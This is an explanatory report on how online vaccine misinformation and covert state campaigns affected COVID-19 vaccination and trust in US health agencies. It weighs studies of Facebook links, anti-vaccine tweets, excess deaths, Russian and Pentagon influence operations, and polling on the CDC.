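The links had 2.7 billion views among about 233 million American users, or 11 to 12 views per person over three months. Links flagged by fact-checkers accounted for 8.7 million of these views, or 0.3%. CIDRAP's *Study*, a summary from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged vaccine-skeptical links lowered them by an estimated 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

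Flagged links received only one view for every 27 users. Dividing the loss per user by that rate gives about 1.3 points per view, close to what the first experiment found for false items. Unflagged links did less harm per view on average, but users saw them hundreds of millions of times.

In January 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* published an article under the headline "A ‘healthy’ doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine", which added that the CDC was looking into the cause. It had 54.9 million views on Facebook, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). Even if seeing this headline was only a sixth as persuasive as seeing a typical flagged claim, it would have done as much damage as all of them combined. Nothing in the headline was false, and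 the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a link in a feed never open it. American newspapers covered three deaths at one clinic during the 1976 swine flu campaign in much the same way.

### From intentions to vaccinations

Together, the flagged and unflagged links lowered vaccination intentions by about 2.3 percentage points, or about 5.4 million people when applied to 233 million users. Allen and her co-authors put the loss at about 3 million vaccinations, which Allen called a "back-of-the-envelope estimate", as quoted in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). This implies that each one-point fall in intentions reduced uptake by a little under 0.6 points. Athey's team used a similar rate, based on differences between American counties, to estimate the value of pro-vaccine adverts.

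The final estimate depends heavily on how much uptake falls with each point of lost intention. If uptake fell by only 0.2 points for each point of intention, about 1.1 million fewer people would have been vaccinated. The advertising trials suggest the rate may be low, because the adverts changed survey answers much more reliably than they changed vaccination. But the rate may be higher for discouragement, because people put off by a headline don't have to do anything, whereas people persuaded by an advert still have to make and keep an appointment.

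The estimate of lost vaccination intentions is also uncertain. Its interval runs from 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points, or about 1.3 million to 4.6 million people at the study's conversion rate.

Some of these people may only have delayed. Most American adults could not yet get an appointment in the first three months of 2021, so people frightened by a headline in January had months to reconsider. *Understanding the rationales and information environments for early, late, and nonadopters* (Singh, Bao et al., 2024) reports repeated surveys of the same Americans. It found many who in March 2021 did not plan to take the vaccine but later did, typically three and a half months after the early adopters. Their most common reason for holding back had been that it was too soon. Of these late adopters, 21% said they took it mainly because of work, compared with 6% of early adopters, so an employer's requirement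 can apparently overcome a lot of doubt, whatever caused it.

If 81% of Americans took at least one dose, about 60 million did not, including young children, so even if the Facebook links account for 3 million people, that is only about one in 20 of them. The direct effect that Allen and her co-authors measured is also far too small to account for the partisan gap in vaccination. In polls by KFF, an American health research organisation, about 90% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had taken a vaccine by the autumn of 2021, a gap of 30 points, while 3 million people are about 1.3% of Facebook's American users. Online stories may have helped to create the gap in other ways, such as by giving politicians material.

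### What the Facebook estimate leaves out

The data covered links but left out videos, photographs, written posts, comments, and other platforms and countries. VaccineNation reports that the researchers therefore call their result a lower bound. If the other steps are right, it is a lower bound for the kind of content they counted. But the total could be too high if glancing at a link in a feed changes people less than reading a headline in a survey. The calculation also treats a person's tenth alarming headline as having the same effect as the first. In De Saint Laurent's third experiment, repetition raised belief but not reluctance, which gives some reason to doubt that.

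The missing formats matter even more for the ratio of 46 to 1, because much of the outright false material about vaccines circulated as video, memes and posts in groups, where a newspaper headline had less of an advantage. Fact-checkers also missed a great deal. Websites with a reputation for unreliability had 5.1% of the views, about 16 times the share that flagged links had, so the unflagged total includes some false stories that nobody had checked. Flagged links were rare partly because Facebook ranked them lower. Its policies may have reduced the flagged figure, but it is unclear by how much, since Broniatowski and colleagues saw no clear fall in overall engagement after the removals. The ratio therefore compares flagged content with unflagged content rather than false claims with true ones.

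The 2.3-point figure also covers only the links that discouraged vaccination, so it is not Facebook's net effect. Many of the 2.7 billion views must have gone to stories that were neutral or encouraging. The figure does not separate ordinary news from the state-run campaigns that were promoting similar stories.

*Long-term resilience of online battle over vaccines and beyond* (2025) rejects counting views altogether. It follows 1,356 connected Facebook communities, with 70 to 100 million users, from 2019 to 2025, and argues that hesitancy goes with a person's position in a network of communities more than with how much content the person sees. If so, adding up views of links would miss much of the influence of groups. The evidence is a correlation, though, and people with doubts about vaccines choose which groups to join.

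Researchers also disagree over whether to call the *Tribune* story misinformation. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín et al., 2025), a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, treats it as misinformation because the headline implied a cause that nobody had established. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news, warns against concluding that mainstream outlets should not publish such material. It argues that many criticisms of vaccines are legitimate and that hiding them could deepen distrust of the media and of institutions.

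Both positions are compatible with the numbers. The estimate of 3 million is for a scenario in which nobody on Facebook saw any vaccine-skeptical link, including accurate reports of an official investigation. No newspaper or platform could responsibly bring that about, and if people had discovered that Facebook was hiding such reports, the loss of trust might also have reduced vaccinations. Better headlines are a more realistic remedy. David Rand, a co-author of the study, said that journalists should ask whether a headline is likely to leave readers with a false impression as well as whether it is true. Better headlines would gain some fraction of the 3 million, but nobody has estimated how much.

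### A model of actual uptake

Experiments on intentions do not test the fourth link in the chain, from belief to behaviour. *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* (Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden, 2024) tried to estimate this link by fitting a model to official vaccination records for US counties between February and August 2021.

Epidemiologists often divide a population into people who are susceptible to a disease, people who have it and people who have recovered. Bollenbacher and colleagues added vaccinated people, and split the susceptible group into those willing to take a vaccine and those unwilling. Each day some willing people become unwilling at a rate γ, which has two parts:

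γ = γₑE + γₚ

Here E is a county's exposure to anti-vaccine tweets, γₑ is the effect of each unit of exposure, and γₚ covers every other reason for changing one's mind. To estimate E, the researchers used software to find 2.2 million anti-vaccine tweets among 26 million that they could place in a county. They then used retweets to work out which counties received tweets from which others. The best estimate of γₑ was about 0.21, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.26.

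From this they calculated that anti-vaccine tweets led about 750,000 people to refuse vaccination in those six months (interval 572,000 to 926,000). In the model, this was under 3% of the 27 million Americans who became unwilling over the period. To estimate the resulting cases and deaths, the researchers applied the average rates among unvaccinated people at the time, 3,870 cases and 57 deaths per 100,000, which gives 29,000 cases and 430 deaths. They say they also allowed for the roughly 6% of deaths that vaccination would not have prevented, but 430 is the figure before that reduction, which would lower it to about 400. They describe their totals as lower bounds, because these people could also have infected others and because many more died after August, when the Delta variant was spreading.

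The interval of 572,000 to 926,000 covers only the uncertainty within the model. A more serious problem is the assumption about γₚ, which lets each county start with its own level of reluctance but has reluctance from other causes grow at the same rate everywhere. During those months Republican politicians and television hosts were attacking vaccine requirements. Attitudes may well have hardened faster in Republican counties, where Twitter users probably also retweeted more anti-vaccine material. If so, the model would attribute to tweets some of the effect of politicians and television.

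The researchers checked their result in several ways. When they shuffled exposure between counties, the effect disappeared. The pattern of retweets did not match the pattern of Facebook friendships, so their measure was probably specific to Twitter. A version of the model in which reluctance also spread by word of mouth gave similar results. None of these checks accounts for counties whose residents have similar politics and follow the same Twitter accounts. The two are closely linked. Among Singh and colleagues' respondents who disclosed their Twitter accounts, the politicians whom unvaccinated people followed most were all Republicans.

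The two American estimates are compatible. Facebook had far more users than Twitter, so it is plausible that Twitter content prevented 750,000 vaccinations and Facebook content up to 3 million. But neither team observed a person seeing a post and then refusing a vaccine, and few other studies have come closer. Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that misinformation has large effects on beliefs, smaller effects on attitudes and a small average effect on intentions. They cite a systematic review in which 49% of studies found that health misinformation harmed beliefs, attitudes or intentions, but few had measured behaviour directly. One study that measured behaviour found lower childhood vaccination in Italy after media coverage of the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism.

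### Deaths

*Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2023) matched 538,159 deaths of people aged 25 and over in Florida and Ohio to voter registration records. Excess deaths were 2.8 percentage points higher among Republicans than among Democrats over the whole study period (interval 1.6 to 3.7).

Republicans and Democrats had similar excess death rates until 1 May 2021, by which time every adult could get a vaccine. Afterwards the Republican rate was 7.7 percentage points, or 43%, higher. The gap was also larger in counties with lower vaccination rates. A difference in general health between the parties would not easily explain a gap that opened only when vaccines became available, so differences in vaccination are the most likely cause.

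According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the study's researchers had no information on individuals' vaccinations or causes of death, Ohio accounted for most of the gap, and the data left out voters with no party affiliation. The estimated gap also depends on the method. An earlier working paper by the same team, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, put the gap after vaccines became available at 10.4 percentage points.

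A partisan gap in deaths does not measure the effect of misinformation. Republicans could have refused vaccines because they read something false, because a politician they admired was dismissive, because they objected to being told what to do, or because they did not think the virus was dangerous to them. Only some of these reasons involve false beliefs, and voter records don't show which ones applied.

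The best-known attempt to isolate the effect of misinformation is a January 2023 report by an expert panel of the Council of Canadian Academies, which assesses evidence for the government. The panel estimated that misinformation had contributed to at least 2,800 deaths in Canada between March and November 2021, along with 198,000 cases and 13,000 hospital admissions. It started from surveys suggesting that about 2.3 million people had delayed or refused vaccination while believing that COVID-19 was a hoax or exaggerated. It then modelled what would have happened if they had been vaccinated as soon as they were eligible.

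That method has an advantage over counting all unvaccinated people, because it includes only those with a particular false belief. But it assumes that the belief caused the refusal. Some of these people would have refused anyway, and adopted the idea of a hoax because it justified a decision they had already made. The estimate also covers false beliefs from every source, so it is not an estimate of deaths caused by platforms. On the other hand, it leaves out people who refused because of other false claims, such as those about side effects, which lowers the estimate.

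Estimates of the deaths that vaccination would have prevented are many times larger. KFF estimated that 234,000 Americans who died between June 2021 and March 2022 would have lived if they had completed a first course of vaccination. Researchers at Brown University and Microsoft estimated about 319,000 preventable deaths from January 2021 to April 2022, assuming every adult had been vaccinated. Both estimates come from comparing death rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and there is little doubt about their order of magnitude.

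These estimates do not account for why people were unvaccinated, although they are often quoted as the death toll of misinformation. Peter Hotez, an American vaccine scientist, has attributed about 200,000 deaths to anti-vaccine campaigning on roughly this basis. The estimates include people who believed the vaccine contained a microchip, but also people who could not take time off work or thought a previous infection protected them enough. In Singh's survey, 24% of the people who remained unvaccinated had said in March 2021 that it was too early, 17% had cited distrust of institutions and 11% a previous infection. False claims could have influenced any of these answers, but people could also have given them without seeing any false claims.

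The share of preventable deaths caused by online content depends on how many unvaccinated people it persuaded, and the Facebook estimate allows a rough calculation. Roughly 60 million American adults were unvaccinated on average during the ten months KFF studied, so 234,000 deaths is about one in 250 of them. If the 3 million people in Allen, Watts and Rand's estimate faced the same risk and never changed their minds, about 12,000 of them died. The true number would be lower if many were young or only delayed vaccination, and higher if other platforms and formats persuaded people whom the links did not reach. Scaling the Canadian figure to the American population gives about 24,000 deaths, but Canada's panel counted false beliefs from any source, and the virus killed a smaller share of Canadians.

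## Foreign state campaigns against vaccines, 2018 to 2024

Some of the people spreading doubts about vaccines online worked for governments, or for companies that hid who was paying them. Such campaigns can do harm by persuading the people who see them. They can also amplify domestic voices by paying them, copying them or making them seem more numerous. And when a government's covert campaign is exposed, people may stop trusting that government, and perhaps vaccines and health workers in general.

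### Russian trolls on both sides

In August 2018, David Broniatowski and colleagues published a study of tweets about vaccines from July 2014 to September 2017. Some came from the Internet Research Agency, a company backed by the Russian government that ran fake American accounts. George Washington University's *Research Finds Bots and Russian Trolls Influenced Vaccine Discussion on Twitter* (2018) reports that the researchers read about 250 of the agency's tweets and found that it had argued both sides. Among tweets with the hashtag #VaccinateUS, 43% supported vaccination, 38% opposed it and 19% were neutral, according to the medical news site MDedge. Many linked vaccines to race or class, including one that claimed only the elite got clean vaccines. The researchers concluded that the trolls wanted to divide Americans and cared little about vaccines.

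Many headlines made the operation sound much bigger than it was. In Respectful Insolence's *Are Russian bots being used to sow division over vaccines?* (2018), David Gorski, a surgeon who has long written against the anti-vaccine movement, pointed out that the study's data included only 899 tweets from known bots and trolls over three years. Part of the data was a 1% sample of Twitter, so the true number was higher but still small. Gorski added that American activists had themselves brought race into the argument by alleging that the CDC had hidden evidence of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism in Black boys, and the trolls may have copied them.

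A later study covered all 2.8 million tweets from 2,689 of the agency's accounts between 2015 and 2017. Only 1,968 (0.07%) were polarising tweets about vaccines, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Polarizing Tweets by Russian Trolls on Vaccination Targeted Groups in 2016*. About 17% of the accounts posing as Trump supporters mentioned vaccines at least once, and more than half of their tweets on the subject opposed vaccination. Only 2% of the accounts posing as liberals mentioned vaccines, mostly in neutral or favourable terms. The researchers think the trolls tweeted about vaccines partly to make their fake American personas more believable. If so, the tweets are evidence that vaccines were already becoming a partisan issue in the United States by 2016.

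Broniatowski told MedCity News (2018) that the study was not designed to measure any effect on vaccination.

### The Fazze network

In August 2021 Facebook announced that it had removed 65 Facebook and 243 Instagram accounts linked to Fazze, a marketing agency that operated mainly from Russia. Facebook's *July 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) describes two waves of activity, the first in late 2020, when the accounts attacked the AstraZeneca vaccine. They mostly targeted India and Latin America, where regulators were considering whether to authorise it. They posted petitions and articles on other websites, then promoted them with memes suggesting that the vaccine would turn people into chimpanzees. The vaccine uses a modified chimpanzee virus to carry its genetic instructions into cells, but the virus cannot multiply in the body.

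The campaign was clumsy. For several days its accounts posted Hindi memes with Portuguese hashtags. About 10,000 Instagram posts used the campaign's hashtags in one week of December, but its Instagram posts drew only about 1,000 likes in total. Its English petition got about 550 signatures, and its Hindi petition got fewer than 900.

The second wave, in May 2021, targeted Pfizer's vaccine. Fazze circulated a document that it said hackers had stolen from AstraZeneca, with a table that seemed to show an unusually high death rate after Pfizer's vaccine. BBC journalists found that the table combined figures from different sources, taken out of context. Fazze then offered influencers money, reportedly €2,000, to spread the claim without disclosing who was paying. Two YouTubers, Mirko Drotschmann in Germany and Léo Grasset in France, published the offers instead. Reporters soon traced the agency,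 and influencers in Brazil and India deleted what they had posted.

Facebook could not establish who had hired Fazze or how it had obtained the document. A seller of a rival vaccine would have had an obvious motive, and the Russian state is a plausible client. But nobody has published proof, so the campaign can only provisionally be counted as a state operation.

### Official accounts and state media

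Russia and China also criticised Western vaccines openly. Russia approved its own vaccine, Sputnik V, in August 2020, before large trials had begun, and the state investment fund that marketed it abroad ran a Sputnik V Twitter account. *Quantifying Public Engagement With Science and Malinformation on COVID-19 Vaccines* examined 75 high-engagement tweets about a journal article that opponents of vaccination were using as evidence. The researchers classed the Sputnik V account as hostile to vaccines because it disparaged competitors and spread conspiracy theories about them. It had more than a million followers, over a quarter of the combined total for the 52 hostile accounts they found, while Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had about 421,000.

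Many of those followers may have been journalists, officials or Russians rather than potential Pfizer customers, but the account reached them without fake personas. The account may also have done little to increase demand for Sputnik V in Russia. In a February 2021 poll by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, 62% of Russians said they did not want the vaccine.

Chinese official media began criticizing Pfizer's vaccine in January 2021, after Norway reported deaths among frail nursing-home residents who had received it. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, quoted Chinese experts who urged caution about such vaccines and accused Western media of playing the deaths down. A few days earlier, researchers in Brazil had announced that China's Sinovac vaccine was only about 50% effective against symptomatic disease. A Norwegian panel later reviewed 100 of the deaths and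 judged the vaccine a probable contributor to 10 and a possible contributor to 26. The coverage therefore had a real basis, but it gave readers little sense of how ill the patients already were or how small the risk was for everyone else.

China also used covert methods, though the best-documented case concerned the origin of the virus, not vaccines. Chinese officials suggested that the virus came from Fort Detrick, the laboratory that the KGB had blamed for AIDS. According to an American criminal complaint, Chinese intelligence officers used fake accounts to promote the idea.

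### The Pentagon and Sinovac

The clearest evidence of a government covertly attacking a COVID-19 vaccine concerns the United States. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) reported that the American military ran fake accounts from a base in Tampa, Florida, from spring 2020 to mid-2021. A senior Defense Department official acknowledged that the military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine in the developing world.

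The campaign began in the Philippines, where President Rodrigo Duterte was moving closer to China and had asked it for priority access to vaccines. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that posed as Filipinos, almost all created in the summer of 2020. The accounts used the slogan "China is the virus" in Tagalog and called Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines fake. One officer involved told Reuters, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud." At least six senior State Department officials objected that a health crisis was the wrong time for such an operation. The military could overrule them because a secret order from 2019 let commanders bypass diplomats when competing with China or Russia.

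The command responsible for the Middle East and Central Asia ran a second version, telling Muslims that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin. In one image, a Chinese flag separated Muslim women from pigs stuck with syringes. Sinovac said its vaccine contained no pork products, and many Islamic authorities held that Muslims could take a life-saving vaccine even if it did.

American officials felt provoked because China had accused the US Army of bringing the virus to Wuhan, and they thought China was using vaccines to gain influence. Neither would excuse telling people that the first vaccine they could get was fake. Sinovac's vaccine was less effective than Pfizer's or Moderna's, but WHO authorised it, and for about a year it was the main vaccine available to Filipinos. Fazze attacked two vaccines in countries that often had alternatives. On the evidence so far, the American campaign was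 at least as deceptive as the Russian one, ran for longer, and targeted people who had fewer alternatives.

It is unknown whether the campaign reduced vaccination. Its accounts had tens of thousands of followers in total, but Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and Duterte threatened to jail people who refused. But by then the country had received only a small fraction of the 140 million doses it needed to vaccinate 70 million people. Many Filipinos had also lost confidence in vaccines during the Dengvaxia scandal, years before the campaign began. By mid-2022 about 70 million had completed a first course. If the campaign caused deaths, it probably did so mainly by persuading people to delay vaccination during 2021, when the Delta variant was killing thousands.

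### Persuasion

The evidence for a large effect comes mostly from comparing countries. Wilson and Wiysonge (2020), in *Social media and vaccine hesitancy*, combined annual vaccination rates for 166 countries with five-point ratings of how often foreign governments spread false information there on social media. A one-point rise in the rating was associated with a 2-percentage-point fall in average vaccination coverage from one year to the next, and with 15% more negative tweets about vaccines.

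This would be an enormous effect if it were causal. A country that scored one point worse for ten years would lose 20 percentage points of coverage, a loss few countries have experienced. *Misinformation on social media fuels vaccine hesitancy*, the researchers' article in The Conversation, explains that the scale runs from "never or almost never" to "extremely often" and covers false information on any subject, so a country could get a high score because of propaganda about a border dispute. Foreign governments also tend to target countries that are already in conflict or badly governed, where vaccination is also likely to falter. Ukraine was a leading target of Russian propaganda in the mid-2010s when its coverage collapsed, but its government had also failed to buy enough vaccine. The study is a reason to investigate foreign campaigns, but it is poor evidence of how much damage they do.

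Studies of individual users suggest the opposite. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 Americans several times during the 2016 election campaign and collected the tweets posted or shared by the accounts they followed. The researchers estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one tweet from the agency, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 tweets a day from Russian accounts, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media.

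Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, received about nine times as many of the Russian tweets as Democrats or independents did. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's opinions or votes. They estimated the change in support for Trump at −0.18 percentage points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

That rules out a large effect but not a smaller one that would still matter. The refusals that Bollenbacher and his co-authors attributed to anti-vaccine tweets amount to about 0.3% of American adults, and a survey of 1,496 people could easily miss a change of that size. The researchers also knew only which tweets were in people's feeds, not which ones they read, and people did not receive the tweets at random. Vaccines also differ from elections, because most voters have firm views about a presidential candidate, while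 someone offered a new vaccine from an unfamiliar company may have none. The Philippines in 2020 is a better example of people without firm views than the United States in 2016.

The strongest reason to doubt that the campaigns persuaded many people directly is that their audiences were small. About 24,000 accounts followed Fazze's Instagram accounts, while the *Tribune* story had tens of millions of views on Facebook.

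### Amplification

A small campaign could still have mattered if it reached people through someone they already followed. By election day in 2016, 75% to 80% of the exposures that Eady and colleagues measured came from retweets, so the agency's tweets reached others mainly through ordinary users. Fazze tried to buy the same advantage by paying influencers, and their paid posts were the only part of its campaign to attract even limited attention.

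None of the studies shows that domestic activists gained followers or posted more because of foreign help, and activists in the United States hardly needed it. Sophie Zhang, who had investigated fake accounts as a Facebook data scientist, argued in *Don't blame Russian trolls for America's anti-vaxx problem* (2021) that the country's false claims about vaccines were homegrown. She distinguished inauthenticity, which is about who is speaking, from misinformation, which is about what they say. Removing every fake account would not have affected Kennedy, cable television hosts or alarming but accurate headlines. Foreign amplification may matter more where domestic opposition is weaker or less organised, but researchers have studied those countries much less.

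### What happens when people find out

The largest measured effect of any state's operation on vaccination came from a CIA operation that was not meant to discourage it. In July 2011 Pakistanis learned that the agency had used a hepatitis vaccination campaign as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. The Taliban then used the story to discredit vaccines and the people who gave them. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compared children who were due for vaccines before and after the news, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts with more support, relative to those with less.

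The study measures vaccine uptake and accounts for existing differences between districts. It cannot separate the effect of the ruse from that of the Taliban's propaganda about it, though the propaganda would have been far less convincing without the ruse. A fake vaccination campaign is a much better reason to distrust health workers than a few hundred fake Twitter accounts, so the figures cannot be used to predict what will happen in the Philippines. Most Filipinos had decided about COVID-19 vaccines long before Reuters published its investigation, so any loss of trust would show up in later campaigns, especially ones with American vaccines or funding.

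People who lose trust after such a discovery are responding to something true. A Filipino who now distrusts American health messages is better informed than one who doesn't. Fact-checking will not change that, because the problem is the agency's trustworthiness. The only reliable remedy is for governments to stop using health advice as a weapon.

Exaggerating a foreign campaign's success can also damage trust. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian operation of 2016 may have had its greatest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which led many to doubt the election. Reports that Russian bots were behind opposition to vaccines carry a similar risk, because they can lead officials to dismiss parents with real worries as dupes of a foreign campaign.

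### Responses and the remaining detectives

Facebook treated the two main covert campaigns differently. It banned Fazze and published a detailed report on the network within three months of the influencers' disclosures. Facebook had easily identified the American military's accounts by the summer of 2020, according to Reuters, but it complained privately to the Pentagon. The Pentagon said that many of the accounts were for counterterrorism and promised to stop posting about COVID-19, but it did not. Facebook complained again to the Biden administration in early 2021, and that spring the National Security Council ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messaging, though some posts continued through April.

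The Pentagon began an internal review in late 2021 and widened it in 2022, after researchers at Stanford University publicly identified some of the accounts. It has since restored a role for diplomats in approving such operations and restricted messages aimed at whole populations. But in February 2024 the contractor that had worked on the anti-vaccine campaign won a $493 million contract to continue providing covert influence services. X removed the Philippine accounts only when Reuters asked about them, roughly four years after most of them first appeared.

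Outsiders were essential in both cases, and several of the organisations that did this work have since shrunk or closed. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which helped expose the Pentagon's accounts, had lost much of its staff by June 2024 after lawsuits and congressional investigations. Meta shut down CrowdTangle that August. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 when Congress did not renew its mandate, and the FBI disbanded its Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. Neither government body would have been likely to expose an American operation.

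Platforms still have the best data, including the login addresses that let X trace accounts to Tampa, but they decide what to publish. The French government agency Viginum has worked to detect foreign digital interference since 2021, and European Union law requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to some data. Investigative reporters and private firms such as Graphika remain active, but they are better equipped to find fake accounts on public feeds than messages in private groups or propaganda planted online for chatbots to repeat.

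## Why trust in health agencies fell, 2020 to early 2025

Foreign campaigns reached too few Americans to explain why so many stopped trusting their health agencies. The likelier causes are the agencies' mistakes, attacks by politicians and hostile content on social media. Weighing these causes requires knowing how far trust fell and when, but the polls seem to disagree. Between September 2024 and March 2025, the share of Americans who thought well of the CDC was 40%, 61% or 77%, depending on the pollster.

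### What the polls measured

Four organisations asked about the CDC repeatedly. KFF counts people who trust it "a great deal" or "a fair amount", a share that peaked at 85% when the pandemic began, according to KFF's *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* (2025). Pew Research Center (2022) asked whether "public health officials such as those at the CDC" were doing an excellent or good job of responding to the coronavirus. Gallup (2024) asks how good a job the CDC is doing overall. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *One Year In* (2026) compares several polls that counted people who trust the CDC's health recommendations "a great deal" or "somewhat".

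| Series | Before or early in the pandemic | 2021 to 2022 | Last reading up to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | 85% (March 2020) | 64% (April 2022) | 61% (January 2025) |
| Pew Research Center | 79% (March 2020) | 50% (January 2022) | 54% (autumn 2022) |
| Gallup | 64% (April 2019) | 40% (September 2021) | 40% (September 2024) |
| Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health | None | 74% (February 2022) | 77% (March 2025) |

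Much of the disagreement between polls comes from their wording. In Harvard's March 2025 poll, 77% of respondents trusted the CDC's advice, but only 65% of the same respondents felt "mostly positive" towards the agency (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2025). Gallup's question is stricter because "only fair" counts as a negative rating. Counting the 27% who gave that answer in 2024 as mild approval would raise Gallup's figure from 40% to 67%.

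Changing which answers count as trust can even reverse a trend. In early 2021, a Harvard poll found that 52% of Americans trusted the CDC, according to MPR News' *Poll finds public health has a trust problem* (2021). That figure leaves out people with only moderate trust, while the 74% from a year later includes them. Comparing the two would suggest that trust rose by 22 points in a year when Pew's rating fell by 12.

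People who trust an agency "a great deal" are more likely to follow advice such as getting vaccinated than people who trust it "somewhat", according to SteelFisher, Findling and colleagues (2023), in *Trust In US Federal, State, And Local Public Health Agencies During COVID-19*. Only 37% of Americans trusted the CDC's health recommendations a great deal in February 2022, and 38% did in March 2025. Polls can give different results even when they use the same answer wording. In January 2025 KFF found that fewer than a quarter of adults trusted any federal health agency "a great deal". KFF also asked about Trump and his nominees for health posts in that poll, which may have put people in a more political frame of mind.

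The size of the decline also depends on when a poll series starts. Harvard's comparable polls begin in February 2022, after most of the fall, so they show a plateau. KFF and Pew begin in March 2020, when frightened people were rallying round officials of every kind, so some decline was likely whatever the CDC did. The share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in general fell from 87% in April 2020 to 77% in October 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*. It was 76% in 2016, so a series that starts then shows no loss.

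Together, the polls suggest that trust in the CDC fell a long way between spring 2020 and early 2022, then changed little for three years. It fell again after spring 2025, mostly among Democrats, once the Trump administration had put new people in charge of the agencies.

Most of the early decline was among Republicans. In KFF's polls, the share of Republicans who trusted the CDC fell from 90% in March 2020 to 40% in September 2023, while most Democrats continued to trust it. The partisan gap was even wider in Gallup's polls. *Job Ratings of Many Key Federal Agencies Decline* (2021) reports that between 2019 and 2021 approval of the CDC fell from 71% to 14% among Republicans and from 64% to 36% among independents, but rose from 61% to 72% among Democrats.

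### The agencies' mistakes

The CDC made its first serious mistake in early February 2020, before it had given most Americans any advice. It sent state laboratories a test for the virus that often failed because of a faulty component. For most of that month, nearly all testing had to go through the CDC's laboratory in Atlanta, and the virus spread unnoticed through several cities.

The change in mask advice was far more visible. On 29 February the Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public and that health workers badly needed them. Five weeks later the CDC recommended cloth face coverings for everyone. There were good reasons to change the advice. Evidence had grown that people without symptoms could spread the virus, and cloth masks did not use up hospital supplies. But because Adams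 had also mentioned shortages, people could reasonably suspect that officials had played down the benefits of masks to protect the supply.

Health agencies were also slow to accept that the virus spreads through the air. WHO posted in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne, and for months official advice focused on handwashing and keeping a fixed distance. In July, 239 scientists signed an appeal asking health bodies to recognise airborne spread. The CDC did so in September but withdrew the statement three days later, and it did not fully recognise airborne spread in its guidance until May 2021. The delay had practical consequences, since ventilation and better masks matter more if the virus lingers in indoor air.

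In 2021 officials overpromised on the vaccines. The original trials had tested whether vaccines prevented illness, not whether they stopped people from infecting others. In March the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, said on television that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus", and the agency qualified this within days. In May the CDC told vaccinated people they could stop wearing masks in most places, and in July, as the Delta variant spread, it asked many of them to start again. That month Biden told an audience that vaccinated people would not get COVID-19. The vaccines still protected people very well against severe illness and death, but many people remembered that officials had promised more. In a 2025 Axios/Ipsos poll reported by EMARKETER, 53% of Americans thought officials had lied about how well vaccines and masks prevent the virus from spreading.

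School closures are the most contested item on the list. By May 2022, 62% of Americans thought the country had given too little priority to schoolchildren's education, according to Pew. Governors and school districts, not the CDC, closed the schools, but many cited CDC guidance when deciding how long to keep schools closed.

*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, makes the best-known case against the agencies. They point out that plans written before the pandemic, including a 2019 WHO review, described the evidence for many distancing measures as weak and warned that the measures could do harm. They argue that officials then adopted these measures with little debate and treated scientists who objected as cranks. They also find that American states with stricter rules did not have clearly lower death rates before vaccines arrived.

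Public health researchers have criticised the book, especially its comparison of states. Governors often tightened rules because cases were rising, which makes strict rules look useless even if they worked. People also stayed home without orders, so behaviour in strict and lax states differed less than the rules did. And delaying infections until there was a vaccine saved lives, a benefit that is easy to underrate in hindsight. These are good objections to the claim that the rules achieved little, but they do less to answer the complaint that officials overstated what they knew. Walensky said in August 2022 that the CDC's performance "did not reliably meet expectations".

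### Which events the falls followed

The early polls don't fit the idea that mistakes alone destroyed trust, since trust should then have fallen soon after each mistake and among people of every party. By September 2020 Republican trust was down to 60%, according to KFF's *Poll* (2020). So about 30 points of the eventual 50-point drop among Republicans came while Trump was still president, before officials could have oversold a vaccine.

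Hamilton and Safford (2021), in *Elite Cues and the Rapid Decline of Trust in Science Agencies*, analysed surveys from March, April and July 2020 that asked New Hampshire residents whether they trusted, did not trust or were unsure about science agencies such as the CDC for information on the virus. From March to July, trust fell from 74% to 25% among Republicans and rose slightly among Democrats and independents. The gap between the two main parties widened from 10 points to 64. The April survey, taken two weeks after the mask reversal, found only a modest decline among Republicans and none among Democrats or independents.

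Most of the fall in trust came after mid-April, as Trump turned against the CDC. In February he had tweeted that the agency was "doing a great job". On 22 April he claimed that the press had misquoted its director, who had warned of a second wave the following winter. On 8 July, a week before the third survey began, Trump attacked the CDC's guidelines for reopening schools and shared a post accusing the agency of lying. Hamilton and Safford conclude that cues from political leaders are the most likely cause.

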